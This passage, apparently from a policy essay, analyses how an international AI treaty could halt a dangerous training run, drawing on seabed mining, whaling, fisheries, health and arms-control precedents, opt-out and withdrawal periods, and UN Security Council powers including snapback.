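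The NORI-D case is a poor test of the power to stop a miner, because the temporary measures were addressed to Greenpeace, which had no contract with the Authority and had never promised to obey it. The Secretary-General said this did not matter, since the regulations did not limit whom temporary measures could address. But he also told the Council that their purpose "was not to impose 'orders' on any party", according to the International Seabed Authority's *Incidents in the NORI-D contract area of the Clarion Clipperton Zone* (2024). If an AI treaty is meant to let its secretariat stop a training run before its council can meet, it should state that the secretariat's temporary measures are binding.

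The timing is more encouraging, because a secretariat that acted as fast as the Authority did in 2023 could issue temporary measures against State A's developer on day 32. The measures would expire by day 122. They would only postpone the rest of the run, because the developer could then resume from a saved version of the model, with about three months of training left.

The Council would therefore have to act before day 122, but in 2023 it was not due to meet in time. The 90 days ended on 25 February 2024, and the Council's next session opened on 18 March. The three-week gap had no practical effect because the protest was long over, but an AI developer could use a similar gap to restart a training run. The Council could have closed the gap by calling a special session, and an AI treaty could require one within days of any temporary halt.

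### Mining under American law

The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention. In March 2025 the US subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that also owns NORI, announced that it would seek permission to mine the Area under US law rather than through the Authority. In April President Trump ordered officials to speed up such permits under a 1980 statute, and the company applied within a week. The Authority's Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The US government denies that the Authority's rules bind it.

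If the American subsidiary mined under a US permit and caused serious damage, the Council could vote to suspend the mining, but no contract would oblige the company to obey, and the Authority would have no sponsoring state to press. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with states outside it, which discourages them from staying out. The seabed rules contain no such restriction, though they forbid parties to recognise rights to minerals taken outside the system.

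The Authority does have some power over two sister companies of the American firm, NORI and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), which hold exploration contracts with it. In July 2025 the Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were respecting the convention's framework. All 21 contractors replied that nothing put them at risk of a breach. In March 2026 the commission questioned two of them further. It asked TOML, among other things, whether the company had helped anyone to appropriate part of the Area outside the convention, or had shared its exploration data for other purposes.

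NORI and TOML filed the Seabed Disputes Chamber's first contentious cases in June, against the Authority. They objected to how the Authority was conducting its inquiry and asked the chamber to suspend it. On 18 July the chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process, according to the company's account in Ocean Mining Intel's *ITLOS Orders ISA to Respect Due Process Rights of TMC Subsidiaries*. The Authority answered that its inquiry "remains in effect", Ocean Mining Intel's *ISA Responds to ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Provisional Measures Orders* reports.

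So the Authority can investigate the two contractors, but slowly. Almost a year after the Council asked for the inquiry, the Authority's lawyers told the chamber that the inquiry's end was "a long way off". According to Greenpeace, the Authority has also extended NORI's exploration contract despite NORI's support for mining under US law. Greenpeace campaigner Louisa Casson said the decision risked showing that companies could use lawsuits to escape the consequences of their conduct. The extension could also be ordinary caution, since the inquiry had not established any breach.

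Frontier developers could avoid an AI agreement in much the same way. State A's developer could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, send it the version of the model saved on day 30, and finish training there. The developer would need enough chips in that country, which is a serious obstacle for now, but copying a model is much easier than moving a mining ship.

### Did State A consent?

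By ratifying the treaty, State A legally agreed to the procedure, including the possibility of losing. This holds even though its government may well protest on day 31 that it never agreed to stop this particular run.

The objection is stronger inside State A, where the legislature approved the treaty but had no say in the order. If every ozone adjustment passed by consensus, for example, no government was outvoted, and only the consent of parliaments was missing. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), American judges had similar doubts about other decisions by the ozone treaty's parties.

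Law of the sea negotiators had the same argument in 1982, over a proposal to let two-thirds of the parties amend the convention for everyone. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, a delegate speaking for several states asked why a majority should be able to change a text that all of them had negotiated so patiently by consensus. The same year, President Ronald Reagan similarly demanded that no amendment take effect without the approval of the participating states, which for the United States meant approval by the Senate.

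The 1994 agreement largely addressed this concern. Amendments to the convention's seabed part need consensus in the Council, and the agreement reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, a description that fits only the United States. The United States could therefore block any such amendment if it joined, but it still has not. An AI treaty that offered the United States a guaranteed seat and a veto over amendments might not persuade the Senate either.

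When consent rests on a procedure, anyone who dislikes a decision can argue that the body departed from the procedure. In February 2026, before it went to court, TOML told the Authority that the Council's request for an inquiry was unlawful because the convention gave the Secretary-General no active role in supervising contractors. State A's developer could make similar arguments on day 31 if the treaty left any doubt about who makes the trigger finding or who orders the halt.

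The argument that State A consented to the procedure is strongest when State A could foresee the decision. If the treaty defines the capability trigger by a published test, and the model passes that test on day 30, State A has little basis for claiming surprise. It would have a stronger objection under a clause like the one in MIRI's draft, which lets the technical body decide for itself which capabilities are "worrisome".

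## Opt-out periods, objections and withdrawal

A state that has accepted a treaty body's power to bind it often keeps a right to reject particular decisions. It normally has to object within a fixed time, the opt-out period, and if it stays silent the decision binds it. Governments find this procedure easier to accept than the ozone adjustment, which they cannot reject. It is also much faster than ratification, where a silent state has no new duty. However, the state hosting a training run has the most reason to object to a halt.

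### What one objection does

Under the whaling convention, a government that objects to a decision is exempt from it, but the decision still binds all the others. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes, a single objection delays the decision for all parties until they resolve the matter at a conference.

Whether an objection frees only the objecting state or blocks the whole decision hardly matters for an order that halts one training run. Only State A has a duty under that order, so if State A can free itself, the order binds no one. The difference matters more when the order halts a whole class of runs. If an objection frees only the objector, the halt still applies in every other country, but if one objection blocks the decision, State A or an ally with no frontier developers can let developers in every country keep training.

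The Chemical Weapons Convention lists especially dangerous chemicals in schedules, which determine what states must declare and what inspectors may check. Under Article XV, the parties can change these schedules without ratification. The head of the secretariat has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Executive Council has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject it. The parties then have 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified of it. If any party objects, the decision goes to the next annual conference, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.

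Russia used this procedure after Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018. The poison was a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the schedules did not cover. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these chemicals, and the Executive Council agreed in January 2019. Russia proposed five families, which the council did not accept. On 9 April 2019 Russia objected to the council's decision to accept the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its decision not to accept Russia's, according to CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia called the Western proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view".

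The conference adopted both proposals by consensus that November, after Russia revised its own. TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds Novichok to banned list* describes Russia as having "later relented", though Russia had also got most of what it wanted. The new entries took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal and about eight months later than they would have without the objections.

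This delay did limited harm because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule. If an AI agreement had no such general ban and relied entirely on a list of capability triggers, developers could lawfully train a model with a newly discovered dangerous ability until that ability was added to the list.

### How long states have to object

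The International Whaling Commission regulates catches through a schedule that it can amend by three-quarters of the votes cast. Article V(3), reproduced in Overheid.nl's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), gives governments 90 days to object to an amendment. If one does, the amendment is on hold for everyone for another 90 days, during which others may object. If an objection comes late in that period, the others have at least 30 days after receiving it to object themselves. The amendment then binds every government that has not objected. United Nations records show, for example, that several unopposed amendments took effect on 5 October 1971, while one that Japan and the Soviet Union opposed took effect for the other parties on 3 January 1972.

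The extra time lets a government avoid a limit that its competitors have just escaped, but it also makes a chain of objections more likely. If State A objected to a halt on a whole class of training runs, developers in State B would have three months to press their government to object too.

Shipping treaties use a procedure called tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. The 1960 version of SOLAS, the main ship safety treaty, required two-thirds of the parties to accept an amendment, and governments were so slow to do so that the amendments adopted under it never entered into force. The 1974 version therefore adopted tacit acceptance. Most technical amendments count as accepted after two years, or after a shorter period of at least one year if the parties so decide. They then take effect six months later for every party except the objectors. An amendment fails if more than a third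 of the parties object, or if the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

Even at its fastest, this process takes 18 months. Governments adopted new security rules for ships and ports in December 2002, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the rules took effect in July 2004. A shipping nation usually gains little by objecting, because its ships need to enter foreign ports and the port state can make the same rules a condition of entry. An AI developer can finish a model without leaving its own country, so foreign governments would need some other leverage, such as control over its supply of chips.

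In civil aviation, a state can depart from an international safety standard if it reports the difference. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts these standards under the 1944 Chicago Convention. States normally have three months or more to disapprove a new standard, which does not take effect if a majority do so. A state that finds a standard impracticable must notify the organisation how its own practice differs, within 60 days of adoption if the standard is an amended one. Nobody has to approve the difference, but other states learn of it and can refuse entry to aircraft that fall short of the standard.

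The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, which require states to detect and report dangerous outbreaks, have the longest opt-out period of these examples apart from shipping. Amendments bind a state unless it rejects them in time, whereas the WHO's 2025 Pandemic Agreement needs ratification, as the South Centre (2025), an organisation of developing countries, explains. The World Health Assembly adopted the latest major set of amendments on 1 June 2024. The Director-General notified governments on 19 September, which gave them ten months to reject the amendments or enter reservations, according to a ministerial answer in the UK Parliament. The amendments took effect a year after the notice. A change agreed in 2022 had shortened both periods, cutting the time for rejection from 18 months to ten.

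The 2024 amendments created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General declares when an outbreak meets a set definition. The declaration is much like a trigger finding, but the measures that follow are only recommendations.

The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025), from the US health department, wrongly claims that they would let the WHO "order global lockdowns". The regulations define the WHO's temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. The department more reasonably pointed out that silence would have bound the United States even after it left the WHO, which it did in January 2026. The United States therefore had a reason to object even though it was already leaving.

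### What objectors did

The whaling moratorium is the best-known case of states using an opt-out. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The measure needed 24 votes to pass. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records that Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected, and that the moratorium became binding on the other members on 3 February 1983.

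Peru withdrew its objection within months. The other three kept whaling and killed 12,327 whales under their objections in the first two seasons of the moratorium, according to the IWC's *Total catches*. Japan then withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988. According to Statista's *Whaling no end in sight*, it did so after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway stopped commercial whaling around the same time under a threat of American sanctions on its seafood. So the objectors changed course mostly because of trade pressure, not the moratorium's legal force. But the pressure had limits. Japan switched to whaling under scientific permits. Norway kept its objection, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and had killed another 15,375 minke whales under it by the end of 2022.

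The moratorium may still have restrained Norway. The campaign group EIA puts Norway's catch before the moratorium at about 2,000 minke whales a year, and the highest annual catch in the IWC table since 1993 is 736. But weak demand could explain much of the fall, because Norwegian whalers regularly catch fewer whales than their government allows.

Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in 1982, so the moratorium bound it. It left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Several members protested, and Mexico declared that it would not regard Iceland as a party, according to documents on Overheid.nl. Iceland killed 1,454 whales under the reservation between 2006 and 2022. An AI treaty could prevent this by barring states that leave and rejoin from making reservations to decisions that bound them before they left.

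The moratorium itself has lasted forty years, even though states can easily exit it. A resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling did not pass at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, which ended on 2 October 2026 (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Iceland's government plans to submit a bill in February 2027 to ban whaling permanently, which would leave only Norway and Japan hunting commercially (Reuters, *Iceland to Push Whaling Ban, Leaving Norway and Japan Isolated*, 2026). But many whale populations could survive a few more seasons of hunting by a few objectors, whereas if State A objected for long enough to finish one training run, it would have the model from then on.

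A lawful objection can also lead to conflict. In 1995 the fisheries organisation for the north-west Atlantic set a limit of 27,000 tonnes on turbot, a flatfish, and gave the European Union only 3,400 tonnes. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Within a week, on 9 March, Canadian officers boarded and seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. Spain sued at the ICJ, which held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction because Canada had excluded such disputes in advance. Canada and the EU had already settled in April 1995, agreeing on a new division of the catch and observers on every vessel. If State A's developers kept training after developers in other countries had stopped, those countries' governments might be no more patient than Canada was.

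The South Pacific fisheries body, whose convention dates from 2009, accepts objections only on limited grounds. A member has 60 days to object, and must argue that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the convention or the law of the sea. The member must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect, starting on the same date as the original. A review panel then has 45 days from its establishment to report on the objection.

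Russia brought the first such case in 2013, after the members divided up the jack mackerel catch and gave Russia no share. The panel agreed that this was unjustified discrimination and recommended a different measure that kept the total catch within the agreed limit. Ecuador lost a similar case in 2018. The north-west Atlantic organisation has since adopted its own review procedure.

This is a much better model for AI than the whaling convention, though its requirement of an equivalent measure is hard to transfer. A fishing state can protect the same stock by closing a different area or season, but it is unclear what measure State A could take that would be equivalent to stopping a training run. In the Russian case, the panel also took about 11 weeks to issue findings after the objection. At that pace, an objection on day 30 would get an answer around day 107.

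### What the waiting costs

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, they would grow over *t* months by a factor of

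2^(*t* / 3.6)

If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(10 / 3.6), or about 6.9, in ten months. The best public models in METR's report had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days. Ten months later it would be about 185 hours, or more than a month of full-time work.

The table applies the formula to opt-out periods that begin with the finding on day 30, assuming that State A has no duty to halt until the period ends.

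| Opt-out period | Example | Growth in time horizons | State A's run when the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | A short period written for AI | 1.2-fold | Day 60, with 60 days of training left |
| 90 days | Whaling, if nobody objects | 1.8-fold | Day 120, run complete |
| Six months | Whaling, after an objection | 3.2-fold | About day 212, three months after the run |
| Ten months | International Health Regulations | 6.9-fold | About day 334, seven months after the run |

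The fastest shipping amendment, at 18 months, would allow five doublings, or 32-fold growth.

The growth figures are only a rough guide to danger. They come from successive models across the whole industry, so they do not show how much State A's model would gain in its last 90 days of training. They mostly concern software and are of little use for judging other abilities, such as designing pathogens. A model with twice the time horizon is not twice as dangerous, and the pace of growth could change. The last column does not depend on METR's estimate. With a 90-day period, State A can finish training without objecting, because the run ends before the period does.

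### Withdrawal

A state that has no right to object can still leave the treaty, and most arms control treaties let it do so after giving notice. The state remains bound during the notice period, whereas it is not yet bound during an opt-out period. Halts would therefore work better with short opt-out periods and long notice periods.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allows a party to withdraw if the party itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and explain the events. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and would be out the next day. By its count, 89 of the 90 days had passed in 1993. Many parties have never accepted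 that it left lawfully, but no ruling settled the question, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this with one sentence requiring a state that suspends its notice to restart the full notice period.

For AI, Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from an agreement that would cap the computation used in training. He imagines a country outside the agreement that is far behind, obtains enough chips to train at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead, and he chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Only 28 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had notice periods that short or shorter.

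Finke's argument sets an upper limit on the notice period from the point of view of a member that fears an outsider, but it does not show that four months is long enough for the members that stay. If State A gave notice on day 30, it would remain bound until about day 152, and its developer could then resume from the saved version with 90 days of training left. Under the NPT's three months, it could resume around day 121. If State A instead gave notice on the day the run began, before any finding, four months' notice would end around day 122, and a halt ordered on day 30 would bind it for only about three months.

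Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI, and he cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty in support. This is an odd example, since that treaty allowed withdrawal with two years' notice, and Japan withdrew. Even without a clause, a state may sometimes withdraw under the Vienna Convention if circumstances essential to its consent have changed radically in a way the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks that an outside country overtaking the members might qualify.

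### Narrower exits and their price

The simplest remedy for a slow opt-out period is to make the decision binding first and hear objections later. The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs already works this way. A decision to place a drug under control takes effect for each party as soon as it receives notice. The party then has 90 days to ask the UN Economic and Social Council to review the decision, which stays in force in the meantime. Under such a rule, State A would stop the run on day 30 and could seek review from day 31. If the finding was wrong and the review took as long as the Russian fisheries case, the developer would lose 11 weeks. The delay would be expensive, but the developer could resume the run, and the agreement could provide for compensation.

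A treaty could also exclude opt-outs from emergency orders while allowing them for everything else. In aviation, states may depart from international standards in their own airspace if they give notice, but over the high seas everyone must follow the international rules of the air, because aircraft from different countries cannot safely follow different rules there. An AI treaty might likewise let states reject a new capability trigger but not a halt based on a trigger they had accepted. State A could still protect its developer by rejecting the trigger, but it would have to do so openly and before it knew whose model would be affected.

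Drafters could stop a state from leaving during a halt by borrowing from the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, and a state that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out remains bound until the conflict ends. An AI agreement could similarly keep a withdrawal from taking effect while a halt applied to a training run in that state. The agreement would need to limit the length of this delay, because otherwise a halt without an end date would make membership permanent. Finke notes that no state has yet tested the nuclear clause, and no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

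Each of these remedies makes the agreement harder to join. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification, and warns that a state with too little freedom inside an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. The ozone treaty has nearly universal membership even though its members have no right to reject an adjustment, which suggests that the problem can be overcome. But replacing refrigerants was a small sacrifice compared with giving up a lead in AI.

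How much a right to opt out weakens the treaty depends on what State A would do without it. If State A would otherwise stay outside the treaty, the opt-out is worth granting, because as a member it would at least have to admit inspectors, share test results and announce publicly that it was letting a dangerous run continue. If it would have joined anyway, the other parties have given up the halt and gained nothing in return. They will find it hard to tell which is true during the negotiations, because a government that wants an opt-out has an incentive to say it will not sign without one.

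## Orders of the UN Security Council under Chapter VII

A treaty right to object or withdraw protects State A only from obligations under that treaty. The UN Security Council can impose a separate obligation because its power comes from the UN Charter, which has no procedure for rejecting a Council decision or leaving the UN. The Council could therefore order State A to halt a training run even if State A had objected to the halt in time or had never joined the AI agreement. Such an order would be difficult to adopt because any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, could veto it.

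### How the Security Council binds states

Chapter VII of the Charter begins with Article 39, under which the Security Council determines whether there is a threat to international peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A treaty body's trigger finding cannot replace this determination, because the finding describes what a model can do, and the Council must make a political judgement about how dangerous that is for the world. The Council has wide discretion in making that judgement. In September 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no one had attacked anyone. Applying Article 39 to a model that could help amateurs design a pathogen would require little, if any, broader reading of the article.

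Article 41 allows the Security Council to order measures short of armed force. It lists cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations, but only as examples. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the tribunal trying him. The tribunal's appeals judges ruled in 1995 that Article 41 was broad enough to cover creating a court. It is probably broad enough to cover a halt to AI training too.

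States must obey under Article 25, on which the ICJ relied in the Namibia case, and Article 48, which lets the Security Council choose which states must act. The Council could order a halt by State A alone, by the few states with very large data centres, or by all states. The order would bind states, not developers, so State A would still need a national law to enforce it, such as the statutes many countries use to carry out UN sanctions.

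Under Article 103, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its duties under any other treaty. Libya ran into this rule in 1992, when the United States and the United Kingdom wanted it to hand over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that a 1971 treaty on attacks against aircraft allowed it to prosecute the men itself, and asked the ICJ for interim protection. Before the judges had answered, the Security Council ordered Libya to surrender the suspects. The ICJ then declined to intervene, because Libya's duty to carry out that decision appeared to override the 1971 treaty. An opt-out under an AI agreement would probably not help State A either. (Article 103 has not stopped courts from reviewing how governments carry out such orders, as the European Union's highest court did in the *Kadi* case.)

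Article 27 requires at least nine of the 15 members to vote in favor and no permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) to vote against. A permanent member that abstains does not block the decision. When the Security Council recommends how to settle a dispute peacefully under Chapter VI, a member that is party to the dispute must abstain. This rule does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, so if State A is the United States or China, it can lawfully veto a halt to its own developer's training run.

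### A resolution to halt a class of training runs

Suppose that the votes are there on day 30. The key paragraphs of a resolution might read:

> *Determining* that further training of AI models with the ability identified in the trigger finding constitutes a threat to international peace and security,
>
> *Acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations, and taking measures under its Article 41,
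>
> 1. *Decides* that all States shall, within 24 hours, halt every training run in their territory that has used at least as much computation as the run in State A had used by the date of the finding;
>
> 2. *Decides* that all States shall prevent their nationals and all persons in their territory from continuing such a run in another State or supplying chips, computing services or saved versions of a model for that purpose;
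>
> 3. *Decides* that all States shall apply this resolution regardless of any contract, licence or other international agreement;
>
> 4. *Requests* the treaty body to monitor the halt and report every 30 days, and *decides* that all States shall give its inspectors the access they need;
>
> 5. *Decides* that paragraphs 1 to 4 shall remain in force for 180 days, unless the Security Council extends them.

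Paragraph 1 defines the class by computation because inspectors can measure it on day 31, whereas nobody yet knows which other models have the ability. This makes the order clear, but it would stop some harmless runs and miss a developer that reached the same ability with less computation. Paragraph 2 covers a developer that sends its saved model to a subsidiary abroad.

With the end date in paragraph 5, any permanent member can end the halt by vetoing its extension. Without it, any permanent member could keep the halt in force indefinitely by vetoing its repeal, as the United States and the United Kingdom were able to do with the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s. A government with its own frontier developers would surely insist on an end date.

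### May the Security Council legislate?

The draft would bind 193 states, though nearly all of them have no such training run to stop. That makes it look more like legislation than a response to a crisis, and lawyers have argued for 25 years about whether the Security Council may legislate.

The argument began with resolution 1373, which the Security Council adopted on 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It named no country and had no end date. Several of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that was not yet in force because only four states had ratified it, so the resolution bound nearly all UN members to duties they had not accepted by ratification.

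Resolution 1540, of April 2004, went further, since it did not respond to any single attack. It requires all states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid private persons and groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials needed for them. India warned that lawmaking by the Security Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan, then a Council member, doubted that 15 states could legislate for all the others, but voted in favour.

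The legal objection is that Chapter VII gives the Security Council something like police powers, which allow it to deal with a particular situation until peace returns but not to lay down general rules for an indefinite future. On this view, states that joined the UN agreed only to the narrower power. The judges in *Tadić* remarked that the UN has no legislature in the technical sense.

Defenders of the two resolutions reply that Article 39 covers "any threat to the peace" and does not require the threat to come from a single place or actor. They can also point out that every UN member submitted at least one report on how it was carrying out resolution 1373, and that in 2014 the Security Council used the same method against people travelling abroad to join terrorist groups. The sponsors of resolution 1540 met some of the criticism by holding an open debate before the vote and adding a paragraph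 to protect existing weapons treaties. No international court has settled the question, and this later practice probably supports the defenders' case better than the text of Article 39 does.

A temporary halt would be easier to defend than resolution 1540 because it would respond to a particular finding about a particular model and lapse after 180 days. A permanent rule that every state must license frontier training would face the full objection. It would also share a practical weakness of resolution 1540, which requires "appropriate effective" laws and so leaves each government to judge how strict its laws should be.

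### How findings on Syria and Iran became binding

Syria is the fastest example of the Security Council adding its own legal force to a technical body's decision. On 21 August 2013, a nerve agent attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on 14 September on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. On 27 September, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body of the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted a timetable for destroying them. That evening, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which decided that Syria "shall comply with all aspects" of the OPCW's decision. The convention did not enter into force for Syria until 14 October, so for more than two weeks the resolution was the firmest legal basis for Syria's duty to comply.

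The resolution's threat of punishment was weaker because carrying it out required another vote. The Security Council decided that it would impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply. Investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine as a weapon, but when other members proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them.

Iran's case took much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, found Iran in non-compliance with its inspection agreement in September 2005. The agency's 35-member board had asked Iran to suspend uranium enrichment voluntarily, to build confidence. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In July, the Council demanded the suspension in resolution 1696, in order "to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA". It imposed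 sanctions that December in resolution 1737 and extended them in three more resolutions by 2010, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

The gap between a finding of non-compliance and the report to the Security Council has since grown. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Reporting the breach to the Security Council took a second resolution (Al-Monitor, 2026), which the board did not pass until 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Under the IAEA's statute, the board "shall report" non-compliance, but the statute sets no deadline. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would need a deadline, preferably one measured in hours.

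### Snapback

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return the Security Council agreed, in resolution 2231, to lift its sanctions on Iran. The Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The solution was a rule, known as snapback, that brings them back unless the Council votes to keep them lifted.

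Any participant in the deal could start the process of restoring sanctions on Iran by notifying the Security Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single Western veto was enough to bring the sanctions back, and Russia could not use its own veto to prevent this.

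In August 2020, two years after President Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal, the United States was the first to try to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran. The remaining participants and the Security Council's president argued that it had lost the right to use the procedure. Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that the uncertainty kept him from acting, and the attempt failed (Congressional Research Service, *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition*, 2026). Even an automatic rule therefore depended on officials treating it as having taken effect.

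France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing a stockpile of enriched uranium more than 40 times the agreed limit. About three weeks later, a resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin on 26 September, according to *Iran* (2025) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work. Neither resolution came near the nine votes needed to pass, so no veto was necessary. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

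A similar rule could work for AI. The Security Council could adopt the draft resolution above in advance and suspend it. The suspension would end three days after a trigger finding unless the Council voted to prolong it. A finding on day 30 would then produce a binding halt on day 33, or on day 60 if the delay were 30 days, as it was for Iran.

An AI snapback that covered the permanent members' own developers would require them to give up more than they did in 2015, when they gave up only the power to protect Iran, and only for ten years. China could stop an American training run by vetoing its continuation, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese run. Neither could start the process without a trigger finding from the treaty body, so only governments that trusted that body would tolerate the arrangement.

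### What Russia and China have done about it

Russia, China and Iran do not accept that the sanctions came back. They argue that the three European states had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure, and so had no standing to give notice. They add that resolution 2231 expired in full on 18 October 2025. The European states answer that they followed the procedure and that six earlier resolutions are in force again, as the British representative said in June 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Their case is much stronger than the American one in 2020 because they had never left the deal, but no court has ruled on it.

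Since then the two sides have fought over procedure. At meetings in March, June and July 2026, Russia forced a vote on whether the Security Council could discuss the subject. It lost each time by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). Russia could not block the discussions because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. But the committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so Russia and China can keep it from operating, and it had no chair. By August, the dispute had also delayed the appointment of leaders for the Council's other committees for a record eight months, according to Massoud's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026).

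On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American proposal, supported by eleven members, to renew the panel of experts meant to monitor sanctions on Iran. The panel was never staffed because members did not approve the experts Guterres proposed (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Jennifer Locetta, the American deputy ambassador, accused the two countries of hiding their forbidden dealings with Iran. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said the proposal had no legal basis. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

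Snapback therefore got the sanctions past the veto but could not get them carried out. Drafting is part of the reason. The sanctions have no end date, so Russia and China cannot remove them by voting no, but a single veto was enough to end the panel, whose mandate ran for one year at a time. Paragraphs 1 and 4 of the draft AI resolution share an end date so that a permanent member cannot get rid of the inspectors while leaving the halt in place.

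Better drafting would not have changed Russia's and China's conduct. A government that regards a decision as void will not enforce it, and the Security Council cannot compel a permanent member to do so. If China regarded an AI snapback as void, its developers could keep training while developers elsewhere stopped. A clause that let only the treaty body give notice might at least avoid the dispute over standing, because no one could argue that the accuser had broken the agreement first.

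### North Korea

Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, demanding no further tests and imposing sanctions. Later resolutions tightened the sanctions until they covered most of the country's exports. North Korea tested five more weapons by September 2017 and still has its arsenal.

In December 2017 the Security Council decided in resolution 2397 that it would further restrict North Korea's oil imports if the country tested another nuclear weapon or a missile of intercontinental range. North Korea fired such a missile in March 2022. In May, 13 members voted for the oil restrictions, but Russia and China vetoed them. The trigger was clear, and nobody seriously doubted that North Korea had met it. The resolution's mistake, which snapback avoided, was to require a new Council decision instead of making the restrictions automatic.

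A Russian veto in March 2024 ended the UN panel that had monitored the sanctions on North Korea for almost 15 years, but the sanctions are still binding. Eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team that October. It can publish evidence, but it has no UN mandate and Russia does not recognise it.

### How quickly the Security Council can act

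After the Security Council debated AI in September 2025, the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, found it ironic that such an old institution was confronting technologies that "evolve faster than diplomatic consensus can form". The table suggests that diplomacy is not always slow. Its last column counts each delay from the finding on day 30.

| Starting point | Binding result | Delay | Equivalent for State A |
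|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW decision on Syria, 27 September 2013 | Resolution 2118 | Same day | Day 30 |
| First North Korean nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | Resolution 1718 | 5 days | Day 35 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Resolution 1373 | 17 days | Day 47 |
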